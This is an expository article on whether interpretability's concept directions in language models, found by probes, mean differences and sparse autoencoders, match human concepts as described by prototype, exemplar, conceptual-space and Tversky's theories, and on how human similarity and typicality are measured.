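# Testing whether concept directions in AI models match human conceptual structure

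## What concept directions are and what it would mean for them to match human concepts

Interpretability researchers study the numbers an AI model computes as it turns input into output. They have found that some weighted sums of these numbers rise and fall with concepts people have words for. One sum may be high when a language model reads about dogs and low otherwise, and another may be high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers treat each sum as a direction in the space of these numbers and name it after the concept, such as "dog" or "truth". They then use the direction to monitor the model or to change what it writes.

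People use their concept of a bird to tell birds from other animals. They also consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and if they hear that an unfamiliar creature is a bird, they expect it to have wings and lay eggs. A direction that separates sentences about birds from other sentences may be called a concept direction, but the separation alone doesn't show whether it has all, some or none of this structure. Finding out requires measurements of people as well as models, and a clear definition of a direction.

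### Activations, bases and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) focuses on two Llama models, a small one with 3,072 numbers in each activation and a large one with 8,192. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions. To get a single point for a word such as "army", Kozlowski and Boutyline ran four short prompts about the word through the model and averaged the activations.

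A concept direction is a line through this space. If *w* is a list of numbers pointing along the line and *h* is an activation, the position of *h* on the line is *w*·*h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …. Researchers treat this position as a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

Describing a point requires a set of axes, called a basis. A model's native axes are the ones it came with, one for each unit or neuron, but we can use others. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of points but not the distances or angles between them, just as turning the grid on a city map doesn't move the buildings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument that native axes often have no particular meaning. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix *M* and the weights that read them by *M*⁻¹, the two changes cancel, so the model behaves identically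 even though its coordinates are different.

The argument fails where the model applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, because mixing the units there would change the output. Elhage and colleagues call the basis "privileged" in such places, but note that concepts may still not line up with it. "Privileged" also has an empirical meaning that bears more directly on human concepts. In this sense, an axis is privileged if it matches other systems, or properties that people name, better than randomly rotated axes do.

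The usual reason for looking at directions at all is the linear representation hypothesis. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the form that most work assumes:

*x* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *x* is an activation, *b* is a constant offset, *d*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, and *f*ᵢ is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that concept is present. The activation for a sentence about a frightened dog would be *b* plus a lot of the dog direction, some of the fear direction, and almost nothing of thousands of others. The sum can have far more terms than the space has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Since the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each concept overlaps slightly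 with several others. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once.

It is unsettled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which every concept a model uses has a direction, from a weak version, on which some do. One counterexample to the strong version is that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line captures. The weak version is very hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any concept without a direction as an exception.

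A model can represent information in different terms from those a human observer would choose, so the results of a test can depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. In one case from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. A linear readout that classified pieces as black or white scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while one that classified them as "mine" or "yours" scored 99 per cent.

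### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the activations for inputs that have the concept, average those for inputs that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first, giving Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. For the concept "bird", the result points from the centre of the "not bird" activations to the centre of the "bird" activations. *Semantic projection* (2018) used an early, related method on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers. It drew a line from "small" to "big" and estimated the sizes of animals from their positions along it.

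A linear probe is a classifier trained to find the direction *w* for which *w*·*h* best separates the labelled examples. This direction usually differs from the mean difference, because a good classifier gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class vary a lot. In the textbook case the best probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes and Δμ is the mean difference. Suppose birds and other animals differ by one unit on each of two coordinates, but the variance within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. The mean difference is (1, 1), but the probe is (1, 1/9), which gives little weight to the second coordinate even though birds differ just as much on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. The probe is a filter, the direction from which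 the concept is easiest to read, and the mean difference is a pattern, the direction along which activations move when the concept changes.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions running from the probe to the mean difference in three language models. They tested each direction as a detector and for steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs, while holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. In all three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness was not the best one for steering it, and the same was true of sentiment. Steering worked better nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So a model's "truth direction" is ambiguous even before anyone compares it with human ideas of truth.

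Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the ambiguity to the fact that the mean difference and the probe's weights are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as lists of the same length. If one coordinate is re-expressed in units ten times smaller, the mean difference becomes ten times larger along that coordinate, while the probe's weight on it becomes ten times smaller. The angle between the two therefore depends on the units.

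The remaining method needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. It computes

*f*(*x*) = τ(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f*(*x*) + *b*_d

The function τ sets most entries of *f*(*x*) to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activation *x̂* close to *x* while penalising codes with many active entries, commonly by minimising ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₁. Each column of *W*_d is a direction, so *x̂* has the form described by the linear representation hypothesis. A dictionary entry, with its direction and activation, is called a latent. Bolik and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on. Human concepts play no part until a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is active and labels it.

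### Why a direction that works may be only convenient

Different dictionaries can give equally good reconstructions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that one can remix the latents in any invertible way after the encoder, undo the remix before the decoder, and get the same reconstruction. If one dictionary has separate latents for speech and music, another equally accurate one blends speech and music in both. The sparsity penalty rules out many such remixes, since most of them make more latents active, but according to Yao and colleagues it does not in general rule out all of them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, add that small changes in training can produce very different dictionaries with similar error.

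The theory most favourable to finding human concepts in activations leaves a similar gap. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) models text as the product of hidden, human-interpretable concepts. It proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained to predict the next token has activations approximately equal to **A** log *p*(*c* | *x*) + *b*, where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of each combination of concepts given the text. But the matrix **A** is unknown and may mix all of these log probabilities together, so the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular axis of activation space corresponds to one of the concepts.

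Good classification is also weak evidence. If 360 words are represented as points in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary exists for every way of splitting them into two groups, however absurd, unless the points happen to be degenerate. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that probes can score well by memorising words, which is why researchers introduced control tasks with random labels. Testing on new words rules out memorisation, but a probe may still rely on properties that correlate with the concept. A "bird" probe may be detecting "has feathers", "flies", or which other words tend to appear nearby. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives directions that separate animals from plants, and then birds from fish, using only how often words appear near one another.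 It finds the same pattern in the language model Gemma 2B. A direction that separates birds from fish therefore arises almost automatically in any system that tracks word statistics.

A direction can be readable without affecting the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into SAE latents and removed groups of them. Removing latents chosen partly by their activation on real inputs flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the latents best aligned with the probe.

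### Four claims of correspondence

The claim that a direction matches a human concept can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

The category claim is the most modest. It says that the things people call birds fall above some threshold on the line and everything else falls below it. The similarity claim is that, across a whole set of items, pairs that people find alike have activations close together and pairs that people find unlike have activations far apart. The axis claim is that the line itself, and not just any line through a space with the right distances, corresponds to a dimension on which people order things. Evidence for the similarity claim cannot establish the axis claim, because rotating the space does not change distances. People who learn that something is a bird revise other beliefs about it, and the use claim is that moving along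 the direction changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

A direction can classify animals correctly yet rank the birds differently from people. Suppose a "bird" direction gives a horse −2, a salmon −1, a robin 1, a crow 1.5, an ostrich 3 and a penguin 4. With the threshold at zero it makes no mistakes, so the category claim holds, but the order among the birds is backwards. According to *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023), Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that English speakers judge the robin and the crow more representative birds than the penguin and the ostrich. Psychologists call this representativeness typicality. The direction can get this order wrong even when nothing goes wrong in training, because the labels "bird" and "not bird" don't specify an order within each group.

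So the axis claim fails, because position along this line does not track how good an example of a bird something is. The robin is also closer to the salmon than to the penguin on this line, so the similarity claim fails too unless the other dimensions compensate. To test how the model uses the direction, a researcher could steer its activation for "robin" further up the line, hoping for a more birdlike robin. If later layers respond to the upper end as they respond to penguins, the text will drift towards ice and swimming. The text may also not change at all.

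*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes this example more plausible. It found that language models form broad categories much as people do, but only modestly match human judgments of how typical an item is of its category.

### What a reader of labels can predict

Which claim is true matters most to people who act on a direction's label. The category claim is enough for sorting documents into those about birds and those about other things, but anyone who treats a higher score as a clearer case is relying on the axis claim. In the bird example, a user who raised the threshold to 2 to keep only the clear cases would keep the penguin and the ostrich and discard the robin. Similarly, a deception monitor set to flag only flagrant lies might miss textbook lies and flag unusual ones instead.

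Steering a model along one concept direction can also affect other concepts, which the direction's label doesn't reveal. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered words along directions such as ugly to beautiful, then had the model rate the same words on other scales. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, also tends to make it "soft". The size of these side effects tracked the angles between the directions, which tracked the correlations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 people. Someone who knew that people associate beauty with softness might have predicted the effect on "piano". This is a practical reason to want directions to match how human concepts relate to each other, as well as having human labels.

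Researchers often blur these differences in their wording. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. Their worked example is refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can decode refusal from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can use them to control refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are the model's mechanism for refusing, or that the finding will hold up against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal.

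## What theories of human concepts predict about directions

Whether a direction should be labeled "bird" depends partly on what the human concept of a bird is, which psychologists have not settled. Their main theories agree about most everyday cases but differ on what geometry a model would need to match human concepts. Under some theories, a single direction could capture much of a concept, while under others even the best direction would miss most of it.

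### Definitions and shared properties

The oldest theory holds that a concept is a definition, a set of properties that all members have and that nothing else has in full. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried adult man. Suppose a model has a direction for each of these three properties, and each direction gives 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The scores add up to 3 for bachelors and at most 2 for everyone else, so a single direction with a threshold of 2.5 separates the two groups. Every bachelor also gets the same score, as the theory requires, because anyone who meets a definition meets it completely.

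A weighted sum with a threshold can't represent some definitions, such as "red or square, but not both". If being red is enough to lift an item over the threshold, and being square is also enough, then a red square scores higher still, whatever the weights. Yet people can learn such rules. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment in which the psychologist Lyle Bourne had taught people rules about geometric forms, including one of this kind. They accepted forms with only one of the two critical properties almost every time, and in a speeded test they accepted forms with both only about 10 per cent of the time. A model could learn the rule too, but it would have to compute a new coordinate for it.

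Many everyday categories seem to have no definition. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected lists of properties from 400 students for 20 items in each of six categories, such as furniture, fruit and weapons. In four categories only one property applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. The shared properties were often too general to define the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. Each item had some properties in common with several others, as relatives do.

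Rosch and Mervis then gave each property a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding the weights of its properties. In symbols, the score of item *i* is Σₖ *n*ₖ*a*ᵢₖ, where *n*ₖ is the weight of property *k* and *a*ᵢₖ is 1 if the item has that property and 0 if it doesn't. Items with high scores tended to be the ones other people had rated as the best examples.

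This score is a weighted sum, as is the position *w*·*h* of an activation on a concept direction. If a model had a readable direction for each property, we could add those directions in proportion to *n*ₖ to get a single direction that ranked furniture roughly as people do, with chairs near the top and telephones near the bottom. Of all the theories, family resemblance is the most favorable to interpretability research. But it assumes that properties are separate items on a list, and Rosch and Mervis themselves allowed that this might be "an analytic myth", because context can change how people perceive a property.

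The theory also predicts which directions should be easy to find. Rosch argues in *Principles of Categorization* that categories are most distinct at a middle or "basic" level. Chairs share many properties and differ clearly from tables. Pieces of furniture share few properties, while kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs. So a direction for "chair" should separate its members more cleanly than one for "furniture" or "kitchen chair". For living things, Rosch found that the basic level among her American students was "tree" and "bird" rather than "oak" and "robin". That makes "bird" a fairly easy case, and researchers who find a direction for it should expect more trouble with "furniture".

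### Prototypes and stored examples

In a geometric version of prototype theory, a category is a single point, often the average of its members, in a space of psychological dimensions. The closer an item lies to that point, the more typical it is. Rosch distinguished the finding that some members of a category are better examples than others from the claim that people store a prototype, for which she saw little evidence.

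The main rival is the view that people store individual examples and compare new items with all of them. Nosofsky's version, the generalized context model, has three steps. It begins with the distance between items *i* and *j*:

*d*ᵢⱼ = *c* (Σₘ *u*ₘ |*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ|^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *x*ᵢₘ is the position of item *i* on dimension *m*, *u*ₘ is the attention a person pays to that dimension, and *c* is how sharply the person tells items apart. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

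*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ)

Finally, the probability of putting item *i* in category *J* is its summed similarity to the stored examples of *J*, divided by its summed similarity to the examples of all categories:

*P*(*J* | *i*) = Σ_{*j* in *J*} *s*ᵢⱼ / Σ_{all *k*} *s*ᵢₖ

For typicality Nosofsky uses the top half of this fraction alone.

These theories differ from each other, and from a direction, even on a single dimension. Suppose spoons vary only in size and a person knows two kinds, small metal ones at position 0 and large wooden ones at position 4. Similarity is exp(−distance), and the prototype is the average, at 2. The table gives the scores of three items under each theory and on a direction where an item's score is its size.

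| Item's position | Similarity to the prototype at 2 | Summed similarity to the examples at 0 and 4 | Score on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 8 |

Prototype theory ranks the medium spoon as the best example, although the person has never seen one. Exemplar theory instead ranks the wooden spoon above it, because the wooden spoon matches a stored example exactly (1 + exp(−4) = 1.02), while the medium spoon is far from every stored example (2 × exp(−2) = 0.27). A new spoon at 3 also beats the medium one, with a score of 0.42, so an exact match is not the whole explanation. The direction scores an oversized spoon at 8 highest, but both theories rank that spoon last. Reversing the direction would only give the highest scores to extremely small spoons instead.

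Prototype and exemplar theories make different predictions here because the category has no members in the middle. If the person also knew spoons at 1, 2 and 3, the summed similarity would be 2.01 for an item at 2 and 1.57 for an item at 4, so both theories would predict that the medium spoon is more typical. To tell the two apart in a model, researchers need categories whose members form separate clumps, because ordinary typicality ratings will rarely distinguish the theories when a category has many members near its centre.

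Human data have the same ambiguity. In one experiment that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs. They were most confident when classifying each club's average description, which they had never seen in training, but they were better at recognising descriptions they had seen often. Other psychologists had taken this as evidence that people store averages as well as examples. Nosofsky's model stored only examples and had one adjustable number, but its predictions had rank correlations of 0.95 with the classification ratings and 0.94 with the recognition ratings.

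The trouble with the oar-sized spoon has an important exception. The squared distance between an activation *h* and a prototype *p* is

‖*h* − *p*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*p*‖² − 2*p*·*h*

If all activations have the same length, the first two terms are constant, so the closer an activation is to the prototype, the higher its *p*·*h*. A direction through the prototype then ranks items as prototype theory requires. This case is realistic because many language models rescale activations to roughly a common length before each layer processes them. However, the direction must run from the origin through the prototype, and the directions given by linear probes and mean differences generally don't.

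When there are two categories with one prototype each, the mean difference Δμ can sort items as prototype theory predicts people will. An activation *h* is closer to the average "bird", μ₁, than to the average "not bird", μ₀, whenever Δμ·*h* exceeds (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)/2, so this threshold assigns each item to the category with the nearer prototype. Δμ can still get typicality wrong, because typicality depends on how close an item is to its own category's prototype, not on how much closer it is to that prototype than to the other.

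People seem to distinguish these quantities. In another condition of Bourne's experiment, forms with only one critical property always belonged to the concept, while forms with both belonged to it three-quarters of the time. People accepted forms with one property almost every time and forms with both only about 79 per cent of the time. Yet when asked to choose the better example, they chose the form with both properties 71 per cent of the time. Nosofsky's explanation is that sorting depends on similarity to one category relative to the others, while typicality depends on similarity to the category itself. If he is right, a probe's confidence that something is a bird is a poor measure of how typical a bird it is.

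### Regions in a space of qualities

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a concept is a convex region of a space, meaning that if two points belong to the concept, so does every point on the straight line between them. The space has quality dimensions, such as pitch and volume, which combine into domains, such as sound. His reasons for proposing convex regions include evidence from how people divide up colours and that such regions are easy to learn. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of his theory.

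Everything above a threshold on a concept direction is also a convex region, so convexity alone doesn't count against directions. But that region has no upper limit along the direction, and many concepts have limits at both ends. Lukewarm water, for example, is warmer than cold water and cooler than hot water. A model might have a good temperature direction, but "lukewarm" would be a band on it, and steering further along the direction would soon leave that band. In two dimensions, marking off even a triangle takes three directions, each with its own threshold.

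Tull and colleagues also define concepts with degrees of membership. If *C*(*z*) is how well a point *z* fits the concept, then for any two points *z* and *z*′ and any *p* between 0 and 1,

*C*(*pz* + (1 − *p*)*z*′) ≥ *C*(*z*)^*p* *C*(*z*′)^(1−*p*)

An item that falls between two good examples of a concept can't have a lower membership score than both of them. The exemplar theory breaks this rule in the spoon case, where the scores are 1.02 at both ends and 0.27 in the middle. Asking people or a model about items halfway between two familiar kinds would therefore help decide between the theories.

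In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a network on simple images labelled by colour, size, shape and position, reserving one coordinate for each. The network learned to represent "red" as a bell curve on the colour coordinate, with its own centre and width. The concept is therefore a region on a line, and someone looking for a "red direction" would find only a colour direction with red as one stretch of it. The researchers built in the separation into domains, so it remains open whether language models learn anything similar on their own.

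The right choice of axes also depends on the domain. Psychologists call dimensions integral if people find it hard to attend to one without the other, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour, and separable if they can easily do so, as with size and shape. In Nosofsky's formula, *r* = 2 suits integral dimensions and gives ordinary straight-line distance. For separable dimensions, *r* = 1 works better and gives city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences on each dimension.

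Unlike straight-line distances, city-block distances change when the axes rotate. Two items that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another are 7 blocks apart. If we rotate the axes so that the whole difference lies along one of them, the items are 5 blocks apart. So human similarity judgments can carry information about the axes when the dimensions are separable. A researcher who compares those judgments with straight-line distances or cosines from a model loses that information.

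### Tversky's objections to distance

All the geometric theories assume that similarity depends on distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, attacked this assumption. In his own theory, the contrast model, each item is a set of properties, and the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

*A* and *B* are the sets of properties of *a* and *b*, *A* ∩ *B* contains the properties they share, and *A* − *B* contains those only *a* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of properties is, and θ, α and β are the weights on each part. Tversky assumed that people focus on the first item in "*a* is similar to *b*", so α is larger than β.

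Suppose the properties that North Korea and China share have a total weight of 3, those that only China has have a weight of 5, and those that only North Korea has have a weight of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. North Korea, the less prominent country, is therefore more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

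Tversky found this pattern in people. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea was similar to "Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. When two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, average ratings were higher with the less prominent country first. The effect also appeared in a task with briefly flashed letters. People mistook a letter for a standard that contained it, such as F for E, 17.1 per cent of the time, and made the opposite kind of mistake 12.4 per cent of the time.

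The cosine of the angle between two activations, the usual measure of similarity in models, is

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖)

The cosine between two fixed activations is the same when *a* and *b* are swapped, so it cannot reproduce these asymmetries. They may often be small enough to ignore. Tversky wrote that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

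Tversky's results on context are harder to dismiss. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. Norway took some votes from Sweden, but that alone cannot explain why Hungary's share rose by 24 points. Tversky proposed that people group the countries they are shown and give more weight to the properties that define the groups. They tended to group Austria with Sweden when Poland was present and with Hungary when Norway was. Austria was a strong case, since the corresponding shift averaged only 9 points across 20 such sets. Still, a cosine computed once for each pair ranks Sweden and Hungary in the same order of closeness to Austria, whatever else is on the list.

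Judgments also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. In one comparison, 67 per cent of one group judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70 per cent of another group judged them more different. The two Germanys had many well-known similarities and many well-known differences. If people used a single distance to answer both questions, only a minority of the second group should have judged the Germanys more different, since most of the first group judged them more similar.

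Distances also limit how dissimilar two things can be when both are close to a third. In an example Tversky adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If a model's activations for Jamaica and Cuba were 30 degrees apart, and those for Cuba and Russia were too, then those for Jamaica and Russia could be at most 60 degrees apart. Their cosine would be at least 0.5, which would make them moderately similar. Tversky thought such cases cast doubt on this limit but didn't refute it, because similarity ratings aren't measurements of angle.

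### Concepts as parts of theories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that no measure of similarity can explain why a concept groups the things it does. They held that people's concepts are part of informal theories of how the world works. For example, someone who sees a party guest jump fully clothed into a swimming pool may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the behaviour, even though nobody would list jumping into pools as a property of drunk people.

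Experiments with children suggest that explanatory knowledge can outweigh appearances. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat. They seem to assume that something inside the animal makes it what it is. A "skunk" direction built from stripes, smell and bushy tails would give the altered animal a low score. A direction that still gave it a high score when the model was given the animal's history would be closer to the human concept.

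Causal relations are also asymmetric, which the angle between two directions can't express. People know that flu causes a runny nose, not the reverse. Suppose a model has unit-length directions *d*₁ for "has flu" and *d*₂ for "has a runny nose", and each concept is read by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Steering one unit along *d*₁ raises the runny-nose reading by *d*₁·*d*₂, and steering one unit along *d*₂ raises the flu reading by the same amount. Any distinction the model makes between cause and effect must therefore come from something else, such as what later layers compute.

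Researchers could test whether a model has learned which concept causes which by steering the cause in one test and the effect in another. They would need to choose the text carefully, because someone who hears only about a runny nose may reasonably suspect flu. In a story where pepper causes the runny nose, steering up the symptom should not give the character flu. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the side effects of steering follow the angles between directions. This fits a model that has learned which concepts go together, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned which causes which.

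### How far the vector reply goes

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) argues that vectors, which are lists of numbers like activations, can accommodate all of these theories. A prototype is one point, and a set of exemplars is several points. Analogies can form a parallelogram, so that the vector for "apples" is roughly "apple" plus "cars" minus "car". The paper suggests that people store one vector for each concept and transform it in different ways to judge similarity, list properties or give a definition.

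This is a good reply to Tversky's asymmetries, and some algebra shows why. Suppose the prominence of a set of properties is the sum of the prominences of its members. Give each item a coordinate for every property, equal to the square root of that property's prominence if the item has it and 0 otherwise. The contrast model then becomes

*S*(*a*, *b*) = (θ + α + β) *a*·*b* − α‖*a*‖² − β‖*b*‖²

The right-hand side is computed from two vectors. If θ = 0 and α = β, the formula reduces to −α‖*a* − *b*‖², so squared straight-line distance is a special case of Tversky's theory. The asymmetry comes entirely from the lengths of the vectors, which here measure how prominent each item is. Cosine similarity divides by those lengths, so a researcher looking for human asymmetries in a model should start by keeping them, although length in a real model may not measure prominence.

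Context effects need a different fix. Nosofsky and Johansen hold that similarity changes systematically as people shift their attention between dimensions. In the Austrian case, suppose Austria matches Sweden on politics but differs by 1 on location, and matches Hungary on location but differs by 1 on politics. If politics gets attention *u* and location gets 1 − *u*, Austria is at distance 1 − *u* from Sweden and *u* from Hungary. Sweden is closer when *u* = 0.6, and Hungary is closer when *u* = 0.3. Lowering *u* shrinks the space along the politics axis and stretches it along the location axis, without changing the countries' coordinates.

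If we choose *u* after seeing the answers, some value will fit either result, so the repair makes a prediction only if the weights come from another source, such as how people group the countries before anyone asks about similarity. A language model allows a more direct test. Researchers could put all four countries in the prompt, measure the activations, and see whether "Austria" moves towards Hungary when Norway replaces Poland. Averaging a word's activations over a fixed set of prompts, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did, would hide this movement.

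Piantadosi and colleagues make a broader argument from the theory of computation, in which very simple systems can imitate any other. A computer can represent a fraction as a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), but *a* is the numerator only because of how the program adds and multiplies pairs. They argue that a concept's vector likewise gets its meaning only from its role in a larger computation. This makes it plausible that brains or language models could represent human concepts as vectors. But a format that can represent anything gives little reason to expect one geometry over another, and if a vector's meaning depends on its role, that meaning can't be determined from its direction alone.

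An example from Piantadosi and colleagues shows that checking a concept's direction can miss a stored fact about that concept. Some systems store a fact by multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In such a system, "Virginia" and "George Washington" might each be a random list of 1,000 entries, all 1 or −1. Their product stores the fact that Washington was born in Virginia, and multiplying it by the Washington list returns the Virginia list exactly. But the cosine between the stored fact and "Virginia" is typically about 0.03 in size, so someone checking the Virginia direction would conclude that the fact had nothing to do with Virginia. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this kind of storage, which works best with unrelated vectors, and similarity, which requires related concepts to have related vectors. They suggest using different transformations for different tasks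 but leave the details to future work.

The case for representing concepts as vectors is fairly strong, but it lends little support to naming single directions. One method Piantadosi and colleagues build on is multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them match human judgments. They say that in this method the information about a concept is spread over the whole vector, and individual coordinates mean nothing in isolation.

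### Where a single direction could be enough

| Theory | What one direction could do | What a full match would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Sort items when the definition is a list of required properties | New coordinates for rules such as "either but not both" |
| Family resemblance | Sort items and rank them by typicality | A readable direction for each property |
| Prototype | Sort two categories, and rank by typicality if activations have equal length | Otherwise, distance from a point |
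| Stored examples | Sort items when a flat boundary separates the categories | The positions of many examples |
| Conceptual space | Serve as one quality dimension | A region, usually in a subspace covering several dimensions |
| Contrast model | Register one property | Vector lengths, and weights that change with context |
| Explanatory theory | Register that a concept is present | Relations between concepts, including which causes which |

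A direction might satisfy different rows for different tasks, because people also seem to use more than one kind of concept. Piantadosi and colleagues cite evidence that people find some even numbers more typical than others, even though almost everyone knows the simple definition of an even number. A direction that ranked even numbers by typicality would match those ratings but be a poor test of whether a number is even. Many researchers now think people draw on prototypes, examples and causal knowledge at different times, even for the same concept. Anyone who says that a direction matches the human concept of a bird therefore has to say which human task it matches.

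## How human conceptual structure is measured

Psychologists infer a concept's structure from what people do in a task, because they cannot observe the concept itself. In some tasks, people judge how alike two things are, and researchers use these judgments to test the similarity claim. In others, people answer questions about one thing at a time, such as how typical a bird the penguin is or whether it has feathers. These answers bear on the category and axis claims.

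### Judging how alike two things are

The simplest task is to show people two words and ask for a numerical rating, but the ratings depend heavily on the question. WordSim-353, long a popular set of such ratings, asked for "similarity" but defined the top of the scale as "very closely related". Its raters gave coffee and cup a higher score than car and train. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, collected ratings for 999 pairs that separate similarity from relatedness. Their instructions contrasted similar things, such as an alligator and a crocodile, with things that are only related, such as a car and a tyre. About 50 people rated each pair on a slider from 0 to 6.

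The MEN ratings, which Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014) describe in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, measure relatedness. Raters saw two pairs of words at a time and picked the more related pair. Each pair appeared in 50 comparisons, and its score is the number of times raters picked it.

People judge "coffee" and "cup" to be related but not very similar. If a model's directions for the two words have a high cosine, the model matches human judgments of relatedness but not of similarity, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which of the two it should match. Relatedness is probably the easier test. Related things tend to appear in the same texts, and Hill and colleagues found that the word-vector models of the time captured association better than similarity.

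People don't fully agree on these ratings either. The average correlation between two SimLex raters was 0.67. Raters agreed more on abstract pairs than on concrete ones, and most on adjectives, possibly because many adjective pairs, such as "cold" and "hot", lie on one obvious scale.

Rating every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, proposed having people drag items around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they are. Each arrangement gives many distances, but a flat screen can't show every pattern of dissimilarity. For example, four items can't all be equally far apart. Participants therefore arrange many subsets of the items, and the method combines the results into one table of dissimilarities. An algorithm picks the subsets to improve the least certain estimates. Because each person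 can produce a whole table, researchers can check how much people differ before averaging their tables.

### Judging one thing at a time

Researchers measure typicality by asking people to rate how typical each member of a category is. Many studies still use the ratings Rosch published in the 1970s, along with others such as Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's from 1978. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether a "bird" direction ranks birds as people do. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that McCloskey and Glucksberg found more disagreement about atypical cases than about typical ones, so the human ranking is less certain at the bottom than at the top. Swapping the penguin and the ostrich is therefore a smaller mistake for a model than ranking either above the robin.

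In other studies, people list the properties of objects. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes two large collections of these properties. Ken McRae and colleagues had hundreds of people name properties of 541 objects, such as "is a tool" for a hammer, and collected 2,526 properties. The later CSLB norms cover 638 objects and 5,929 properties.

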